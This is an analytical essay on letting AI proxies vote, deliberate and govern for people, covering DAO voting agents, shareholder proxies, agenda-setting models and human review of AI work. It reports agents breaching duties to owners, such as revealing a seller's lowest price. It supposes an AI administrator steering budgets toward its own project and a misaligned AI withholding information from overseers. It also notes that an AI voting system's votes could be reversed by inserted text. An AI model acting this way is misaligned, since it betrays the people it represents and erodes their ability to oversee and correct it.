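Suppose AI agents misstate one in five of their owners' opinions and the owners catch a tenth of the errors, so 18% of opinions stay wrong. A better model misstates one in twenty, but the owners relax and catch only one error in a hundred, so about 5% stay wrong. Someone who cares only about accurate results should prefer the second arrangement, even though the owners have almost stopped taking part in it.

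### Helping people talk to each other

AI can also help people deliberate without replacing them. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind that Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024. People write their opinions and then criticize a draft statement, as in the sessions Jarrett and colleagues used to test their proxies. The system chooses the draft by writing several statements and predicting how each group member would rank them.

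More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and views within groups tended to converge. Unlike Habermolt's users, the participants wrote the opinions and criticisms themselves, so the system could misjudge what they would agree on but could not invent opinions for them. They also had to read what the group had produced.

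*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a 2026 sequel by Tessler and colleagues, discusses the political scientist James Fishkin's argument that it is hard to achieve mass participation, thoughtful discussion and political equality together. An AI mediator can process thousands of opinions, but Low and colleagues point out that each participant still has to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Habermolt removes this demand on people's time by not requiring them to take part themselves.

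Anthis and colleagues tested three ways for 746 people to help divide a budget for AI safety among four priorities. In one, people joined the discussion themselves. In another, an agent interviewed them and spoke for them. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. Most people liked taking part themselves best and preferred having an agent to leaving everything to one system.

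The agents came fairly close to direct participation. They closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. But people changed their views more when they took part themselves, which supports the argument that people who send a proxy miss some of the education that politics provides.

Even in the direct discussion, each person talked to four AI agents playing other people, so the experiment cannot show what people lose when they stop hearing from their neighbors.

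Anthis and colleagues chose a budget because agents agreed too easily on general principles, much as a town can agree that children should be safe on their way to school without deciding whether to pay for a crossing. When they had agents represent simulated people and draft a written policy, every discussion ended at the first opportunity. Low and colleagues found a related problem in Habermolt when they compared its winning statements with ones a single AI system wrote from the same opinions. AI judges decided that Habermolt's agents would more often recognize its statements as their own, but these statements were usually too vague for an official to act on. An instruction to be specific had the opposite effect.

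### Predicting how someone will vote

A vote is less vague, and researchers can check a predicted vote against a real choice. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* includes a test with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers had compared pairs of policies from a list of 67 in the programs of Lula and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on some of these choices and had them predict others.

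The researchers compared the models with a simple rule that left-wing people always chose Lula's policies and right-wing people Bolsonaro's. The models were generally more accurate, so they had learned something about individuals beyond their political side. The models also helped estimate the whole group's preferences from a sample of its members. Current models would probably do better than the early ones tested, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. But predicting better than this rule is a low standard for a proxy that will vote on somebody's behalf.

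Matching a group's decisions is easier still. *DAO-AI* (2025) had an AI voter decide on more than 3,000 past proposals in online organizations and found that its votes strongly agreed with the actual results. A proxy could match a group's results this way while misrepresenting every member who is regularly outvoted. Members of these organizations approve most proposals, so a program that always voted yes would also agree with many of the results.

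Proxies that bargain can fail their owners in more ways, since they can reveal secrets or accept terms that nobody authorized. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on tasks such as disputing a refund or selling a bicycle. It counted a success as faithful only if the agent kept its duties to the user, which included loyalty, confidentiality and staying within its authority. The models succeeded faithfully in 6% to 75% of cases, and in 48% of the agreements they reached, the agent broke at least one duty. An owner who saw only that her bicycle had sold would often not know that the agent had first revealed her lowest price to the buyer.

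### Voting for shareholders

Investment funds hold shares for millions of people, and fund managers usually cast the votes attached to those shares. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each investor an AI proxy that learns from interviews and past choices. The proxy would explain its votes, and the investor could correct it.

The proxy estimates the probability *π*ᵢ that each investor *i* would support a proposal. Each investor's weight *v*ᵢ is their share of the money in the fund. Support for the proposal is the sum of *v*ᵢ*π*ᵢ over all investors. Alternatively, the fund could round each probability to a yes or a no before summing.

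Rounding each investor's probability of support to a yes or no can change the result. Suppose three investors own 55%, 25% and 20% of a fund, and their probabilities of supporting a proposal are 0.45, 0.9 and 0.8. Weighting these probabilities by ownership gives 63% support. If the fund rounds them first, the largest investor counts as a no and support falls to 45%. Whoever chooses the method may therefore decide a close vote, even if every proxy is accurate.

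Fulay and colleagues have not tried the scheme with real investors, but they think it could give small investors more influence because they rarely vote now. When the fund company Vanguard let investors choose among several voting policies, only 2% of those eligible did so. Inattention is common even without AI, and an AI proxy that an investor ignores may still represent her better than a manager who has never asked what she wants. Fulay and colleagues also warn that investors might lose the ability to understand the issues if they handed every decision to AI.

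Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* discusses reports that JPMorgan is replacing outside advisers with an AI system called Proxy IQ for votes on $7 trillion of clients' assets. Proxy IQ does not give each investor their own AI proxy. The author, a political scientist, built a similar system and got it to agree with ISS, a leading advisory firm, on more than 90% of 35 shareholder proposals. Someone still has to choose the principles such a system follows, and small changes in its instructions noticeably altered how often it agreed with ISS. The author could also sometimes reverse a vote by adding text to a proposal.

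### Agents with real votes

The clearest case of personal AI agents casting votes that counted comes from a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), where holders of a digital token vote online on rules and spending. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that turnout in DAOs averages 6.3% and that the top tenth of voters control about 76% of the voting power.

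In September 2024, the DAO that governs Arbitrum, a cryptocurrency network, lent the voting power of 7 million tokens for a year to Event Horizon, a project meant to get more small holders to vote. Event Horizon reported that only about 10 to 15 people voted on each proposal in the first six months. It then offered AI agents that people could set up by answering questions for less than two minutes, and had more than 150 agents within two weeks.

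An owner tells the agent in general terms what they want, and it votes accordingly until told otherwise. It reports back, and the owner can overrule it. In its announcement, Event Horizon argued that 1,000 agents with 95% accuracy were clearly better than 10 people voting for themselves, because "There is no inherent virtue in human action itself". It proposed treating continued use as a sign that owners were satisfied. Habermolt's experience suggests that this inference is unreliable, since owners who are content and owners who have forgotten about their agents behave the same way. Event Horizon also kept the power to read every conversation and freeze suspicious agents, mainly to stop one person from running many of them.

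Other members objected that they had lent the votes to increase human participation. In May 2025, L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* asked the DAO to decide whether to approve the change and how much voting power the agents should have. According to an update in the same thread, members voted in early June to cut the agents' voting power from 7 million tokens to 100,000. Event Horizon supported the proposal. Its own voters, who by then voted through agents, split 189 for the cut, 25 for no change and 3 for ending the loan, according to a later post.

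Some members also complained about poor results, so the vote was only partly a defense of human participation. But several members who liked AI agents still thought the DAO should have approved them first. They cared about who authorized the proxies as well as how well the proxies voted.

Shreves writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* that the loan expired around September 2025 and the project effectively ended. However, Goverland's *AGV* (2025) shows Event Horizon's voters casting 385 votes in a council election that closed on December 3. Several other companies offering tools for DAOs closed between September 2025 and March 2026. Many had never found a way to make money, so their closure is weak evidence about whether AI agents can represent people.

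Other DAOs are still trying to use AI representatives. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) mentions the UOMI Network, where agents vote on behalf of token holders under rules set in advance. House of Stake, the governing body of the NEAR network, describes the AI delegates it is developing in *Stanford OpenLab Research Partnership*. Xia and colleagues reviewed five research systems for AI in DAO governance and found that nobody had used any of them in a working DAO with real stakes.

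### Governments

Governments have used AI to support public discussion, but there is no clear case of a government letting citizens' personal AI agents make binding decisions. Anthis and colleagues note that the city government of Washington, D.C. adopted a platform called Deliberation.io in 2025 to help residents discuss public questions. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister gave an AI system named Diella the title of minister and a role in public procurement, but it acts on behalf of the government rather than any particular citizen.

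Therefore, no one knows how closely people would watch a proxy that could raise their taxes or close their children's school. They might check it far more often than Habermolt's users do, because they would lose something if it made a mistake. People who wanted to manipulate the proxies would also have more to gain. No one knows whether the losing side would accept a close result, or whether owners who checked carefully in the first year would still do so in the tenth.

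A town could learn some of this without giving agents any power. Before each meeting, residents' agents could cast trial votes, which the town would compare with the residents' own votes after the discussion. Over a few years, this would show how often the agents were wrong and how often the discussion changed people's minds. It would not show whether residents would keep attending once the agents' votes counted.

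## Keeping agenda-setting, vetoes and value choices with people

A town that does not let AI proxies vote could still have AI systems draw up plans for a road, estimate what each would cost, and build the one residents chose. This is partial delegation, in which AI does much of the work while people keep certain decisions, such as what goes on the agenda, whether to veto a plan, or which goals to pursue. How well it protects process-dependent values depends on which stages of a decision people keep.

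### The stages of a decision

| Stage | In Ana's town | What residents lose if AI does it |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the question | Someone complains that the road is dangerous | Control over what the town attends to |
| Listing options | A crossing, a wider road, a school bus | Authorship, and the chance to invent something |
| Predicting results | Estimating costs and injuries | Usually little, apart from some understanding |
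| Weighing values | Comparing safety with quiet | Authorship, and the experience of changing one's mind among neighbors |
| Choosing | Voting | Equal standing and authorization |
| Carrying out | Building the crossing | Little in this case, but nearly everything in a craft |
| Reviewing | Checking the crossing two years later | Accountability, and learning from mistakes |

Partial delegation suits self-government better than it suits crafts. Few residents mind who pours the concrete once they have decided what to build. But if villagers chose the design of every boat and left the building to a robot, they would lose their craft. Some mathematicians want to direct their subject and care most about which questions people ask, while others want to find the proofs themselves.

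Wheeler and colleagues describe delegation as a mix of execution, collaboration, leadership and authority. Many people in their survey wanted to keep the final say. In the town, that would cover only the choosing stage, and it might be no more than a right to refuse.

### Why a veto is weak

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied local budgets that an official, whom they called the agenda setter, proposes and voters can only accept or reject. If voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the law sets and the official cannot change.

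Suppose the fallback is 0, the residents want to spend 40, and the setter wants to spend 100. If residents dislike overspending as much as underspending, 80 is as bad for them as 0, because each is 40 away from what they want. The setter can therefore propose 80 and get it accepted. If residents wrote the proposal, they would get 40. Their veto guarantees only that they end up no worse off than if they had refused.

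A better fallback makes the veto stronger. If spending went to 30 after a rejection, residents would refuse anything above 50. Romer and Rosenthal noticed that, strangely, voters can be better off when the setter may spend some money without asking. If an administrator can spend 30 on its own authority, it ends up spending 50, rather than the 80 it would spend if it needed permission for every dollar.

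Before 1987, an Oregon school district whose voters rejected a budget often had to fall back on little or no spending. From 1987 to 1990, such a district kept at least the previous year's amount. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this change sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the consequences of rejecting them.

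The original model assumes that the setter makes a single offer, knows what every voter wants, and prefers the largest possible budget. An aligned AI would propose 40, but an AI system built to improve roads might push for more road spending without any hostile purpose. Romer and Rosenthal thought a school superintendent might likewise push for a large budget out of a sincere belief in schools. The AI system could also predict residents' votes better than a superintendent can, and so find the highest figure they would accept.

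Voters can do even worse when the setter makes one proposal after another. Suppose a town splits a budget of 90 equally among its three districts, and an AI administrator wants the money for a project of its own. It first offers 31 to each of the first two districts and nothing to the third, leaving 28 for the project. It then offers 32 to the first district, nothing to the second and 1 to the third, leaving 57. Finally, it offers nothing to the first, 1 to the second and 2 to the third, leaving 87. Each proposal passes because two of the three districts get more from it than from the previous allocation.

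The districts in this example look only one step ahead. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) proves that, whatever the fallback, a setter who can keep proposing gets their favorite outcome even against voters who look further ahead. The proof applies where there are many possible compromises, as when groups divide money, but not to the single budget figure, because once spending reaches 40 no majority wants more.

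Residents would gain a great deal from the right to propose amendments. One resident could counter the offer of 80 with 60, and another could then propose 40, which no other figure would beat. Amendments would not settle the dispute among the three districts, since two of them can always gain by taking from the third. For that, the town would also need a rule, such as equal shares unless all three agree to something else.

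Residents also have to judge proposals they may not fully understand. Lupia (1992) examined elections in which voters know the current situation better than the proposed change and are unsure what the proposer wants. Voters can still learn something from endorsements they trust. They can also learn from the cost of getting a proposal onto the ballot, because a proposer who pays it must expect a substantial gain. An AI system could draft a thousand proposals for almost nothing, so voters would learn very little from the cost. They would have to rely more on endorsements, perhaps from a competing AI system with no stake in the result.

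### Formal and real authority

Residents could control both the agenda and the vote and still have little influence if they depended on an AI system for information. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A company's shareholders, for example, have formal authority over its board. But top executives may dominate the board, and they often rubber-stamp projects that their divisions propose.

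In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal with formal authority and an agent investigate several projects, some of which would be disastrous. The principal has probability *E* of learning what the projects are worth, and the agent has probability *e*. If the principal knows, she picks her own favorite. If only the agent knows, she accepts his recommendation, because choosing blindly could be much worse. So the agent has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

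Let *B* be what the principal gains from her favorite project, and *αB* what she gains on average from the agent's favorite. Before subtracting the cost of her own investigation, she expects

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

Suppose residents investigate one matter in ten and the AI understands 95% of all matters. The AI's recommendation then determines the outcome in 85.5% of matters, and the residents' own judgment does so in 10%. In the remaining 4.5%, nobody knows enough to act. If the AI's favorite plans are worth 80% as much to residents as their own favorites, residents get about 78% of the most they could have had.

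Investigating one more matter raises the residents' expected gain by *B*(1 − *eα*), which is 24% of *B* in this example. If the AI improved until it understood 99% of matters and its favorite plans were worth 99% as much to residents as their own, the increase would fall to 2% of *B*. Residents who cared only about results would then have little reason to keep investigating, and real authority would pass to the AI without any change in the town's rules. Residents who value deciding for its own sake have another reason to investigate, which the formula leaves out.

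Overload and urgency also shift real authority to the agent. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it arrives. Residents who first heard about a road when the AI presented its finished plan would be in much the same position.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, people show less initiative when they expect to be overruled, which is a reason to leave agents alone. AI systems may work equally hard either way, in which case close supervision would have a smaller downside than it does with human staff. But Aghion and Tirole also found that an agent whose aims differ sharply from the principal's may tell her less when she has the power to overrule him. Keeping formal authority over a misaligned AI could therefore leave residents with worse information.

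### Choosing values and leaving the facts to AI

In one popular division of labor, people choose the values and AI systems establish the facts. This works well for some questions, such as whether a bridge can carry a bus. The answer does not depend on what residents want, so they can leave the calculation to an engineer or a machine.

Keeping value choices with people works less well when they discover their goals while working on the means. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI systems to judges, who have to apply general rules to cases that nobody foresaw. He cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that people making rules for the future suffer from both "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". Hart's example was a rule against vehicles in a park, written by people who were thinking of cars. When a child turns up with an electric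 toy car, they have to decide for the first time how much peace and quiet they would give up for children's enjoyment, and more facts about toy cars would not tell them.

Similarly, Ana's town might ask an AI system for the cheapest safe route to the school and learn that it requires cutting down a row of old trees. Many residents had never thought about the trees, but now find they would pay a good deal to keep them. If the AI had simply built that route, it would have followed their stated goal and still done something they did not want.

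Factual predictions also depend on values. A forecast of injuries, costs and travel times may leave out the noise outside a nursing home. Whoever chose which effects to include has already decided part of what matters, even if every number is correct.

The town could test how far residents can separate choosing their values from choosing a plan. Residents would first say how much weight they gave to considerations such as safety, cost and quiet, and an AI system would pick the plan that scored highest. They would then study all the plans and vote. If they nearly always chose the AI's plan, they could set the weights and leave the rest to the AI. If they often chose another plan and decided that their original weights had been wrong, they needed to see the details to find out what they wanted. Setting the weights alone would probably be enough for road repairs but not for a new town square.

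Caputo's account of judging suggests a way to handle the failures. Judges work out what a general rule means by applying it to one case after another, and they give reasons that guide later judges. Residents could decide a few difficult cases each year and explain their reasons, and AI systems could follow those decisions in routine cases. The systems would have to send back any case that the earlier decisions did not cover, and people would need to check that the systems recognized such cases.

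OpenAI divides its research somewhat like this. In September 2026 it reported that its agents could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Choosing the next idea usually requires understanding the last result, so researchers who want to keep choosing ideas cannot entirely give up the work of understanding results.

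### How closely people review AI's work

People still take part in most programming at Google DeepMind. According to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), AI wrote 91.3% of the company's code changes as of September 2026, but only 11.9% of changes went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. A human steered or contributed to the other 88%. If both figures cover the same changes, AI wrote at least 79% of them with a person guiding it.

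Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that AI was automating some parts of research while humans remained involved, and that research as a whole had not sped up significantly. By late November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

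The 88% figure counts exchanges, not who decided. It would count three messages telling the AI to continue as human involvement but leave out a single message setting out an entire design. Engineers also probably step in mainly because the AI still needs help, and how much it needs varies a lot by task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks that involved running trained models. As AI improves, people may step in less often, even if they would have liked to keep deciding.

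The figure also doesn't show how carefully people checked the AI's work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that most existing data measure what AI can do, and proposes tracking whether people's ability to oversee research keeps up with its pace.

Research on other kinds of work suggests that people often review AI output poorly. Wheeler and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's recommendations without making the joint decisions more accurate, partly because people also followed wrong advice. In another study they cite, knowledge workers who had more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. Features that made people stop and think reduced overreliance but also made the systems less convenient or satisfying to use. Clinicians in one study were more selective, accepting parts of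 an AI's treatment recommendations and rejecting or postponing others.

Careful review also takes time. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's agents do three days' work for every day's work by its human researchers. If checking a piece of work takes a quarter as long as doing it, researchers who checked everything would spend three-quarters of each day checking. If the agents did twelve days' work instead of three, each day's output would take three days to check.

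Reviewing a random sample takes much less work than reviewing every decision. If an AI system gets 1% of its decisions badly wrong, someone who carefully examines 300 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. This helps residents judge whether to keep the system, though it doesn't correct errors in the decisions nobody examined.

### Losing the ability to take decisions back

Reviewing an AI's decisions, even carefully, may not preserve people's ability to make their own. Residents who check an AI's budgets practice judging solutions, but they get much less practice noticing problems, inventing options, or committing to a choice before the outcome is clear. They may also get worse at judging budgets, because they learned what a good one looks like partly by writing them.

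People are likely to hand over the hardest and most time-consuming decisions first, and these are often the ones that taught them most. The loss of skill could be hard to notice, because residents might still comment sensibly on budgets years after losing the ability to produce one. If the AI performed well, no emergency would expose the problem, and paying people to stay in practice would look like a waste.

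One objection is that many people judge work they could never do, as music critics do when they recognize a bad performance of a concerto they can't play. This is a good reason to think review can remain a useful check on quality, but a critic can't take over from the pianist halfway through. Some kinds of review also teach more than others. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who questioned the AI's code until they understood it learned more than those who let the AI write everything.

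Losing the ability to govern would also weaken the residents' veto and give the AI administrator more power, even if nobody intended this. While the residents can still run the town reasonably well, they can refuse the AI's budget with little harm. After thirty years without practice, they might face unpaid bills and burst pipes if they refused. In the budget example, this is like the fallback dropping from 30 to 0, which raises the largest amount the setter can get accepted from 50 to 80.

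Airlines face a similar problem, so they send pilots back to simulators to practice emergencies that automation usually prevents. A town could write one budget a year without AI and run some services by hand for a week. It could also give residents old problems whose outcomes are known and check whether their decisions get worse from year to year. These exercises would take time and money, and the town would have to keep funding them even when they seemed least necessary.

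### What it costs to make AI wait

Keeping decisions with people creates a competitive disadvantage mainly when AI systems have to wait for their answers. An AI that works for time *w* and then waits for time *h* runs at *w*/(*w* + *h*) of its full speed. If it works for ten minutes and waits an hour for approval, it completes one task every 70 minutes. If it worked ten times as fast, each task would still take 61 minutes, so its output would rise by only about 15%.

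This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the steps that cannot be sped up limit the speed of the whole process. People are not the only slow step. Huxiu points out that large training runs take months and new data centers take years. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* cites a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that AI helps scientists less in the laboratory than elsewhere. People who decide while an experiment or a training run is still going do not delay the process.

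### Three designs

People could use their limited time in several ways. They might make rare decisions about goals, such as a yearly vote on what AI systems should aim for. They might make regular local decisions with real stakes, as the town meeting does. Or they might review everything AI systems propose to do.

The table gives rough estimates of how much each arrangement slows the AI, assuming that the AI stops for one week a year during the vote on goals, that local matters make up 5% of all work and proceed at half speed, and that under full review the AI waits an hour after every ten minutes of work. The last column shows how long a 99-to-1 lead would last against a rival that never waits and doubles its resources every year, if both sides reinvested everything.

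| Design | Values it keeps | Values it mostly loses | Loss of speed | How long the lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare decisions on goals | Authorization and equal votes on the largest questions | Authorship of everyday life, practice in governing | 2% | About 340 years |
| Regular local decisions | Authorship, timing, practice, answering to neighbors | A say in distant or very large matters | 2.5% | About 270 years |
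| Review of everything | Formal authority over every action | Most real authority, and time for anything else | 86% | About 8 years |

The assumptions are only illustrations, but the difference between full review and the other designs is so large that it would remain even if the assumptions changed considerably.

Voting on goals once a year would take little time and effort, and it would give everyone an equal vote on the questions with the largest consequences. However, residents would know little about many of these questions, and AI systems would supply most of the information and probably the options. The AI systems would therefore have the most real authority over the most important decisions. Residents could limit that authority by keeping the right to add their own proposals and by making last year's goals the fallback. AI systems could also keep pursuing last year's goals during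 the vote, which would remove most of the delay. But an annual vote would give residents little more practice than a national election does.

Regular local decisions keep more of what residents wanted from self-government. Parents could decide about the school while their children attended it, and people would live with the results of their votes. Residents also drive on the road and know the teachers, so they have much of the relevant information and a better chance of keeping real authority. But they would have no say in how AI systems invested their wealth or defended them from rivals.

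Residents' decisions must have real consequences, so the town will sometimes make bad ones. If an AI system quietly corrected each mistake, residents would learn little and would not really be governing. If it never stepped in, some children would attend a worse school than they could have had. As a compromise, the system could warn residents about any mistake but stop them only when a decision would cause serious and permanent harm. The loss from worse decisions is separate from the loss caused by waiting, and residents might reasonably accept it.

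If residents had to approve every action, they would spend their days reacting to the AI's drafts and would have time to understand only a few of them, so this design is less safe than it looks. Full review makes more sense for a short list of dangerous or irreversible actions, such as using a weapon, where a delay does little harm compared with a mistake.

A town could combine a yearly vote on goals with regular local decisions, and examine a random sample of everything else. On the same assumptions, AI systems would lose a little over 4% of their speed, and the lead would last about 150 years. The fishing village could build its boats throughout, since no AI system has to wait for them. Mathematicians could choose which problems AI systems work on. This would satisfy those who want to direct the subject, but not those who want to find the proofs themselves.

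Somebody would still have to sort questions into goals, local matters and everything else. An AI system that did the sorting would control much of the agenda, because it could classify an awkward question as routine. Residents could keep this power with a rule letting, for example, any 200 of them move a question onto the meeting's list. They would have to use the rule sparingly, since every question they moved would take up meeting time and might leave an AI system waiting for the answer.
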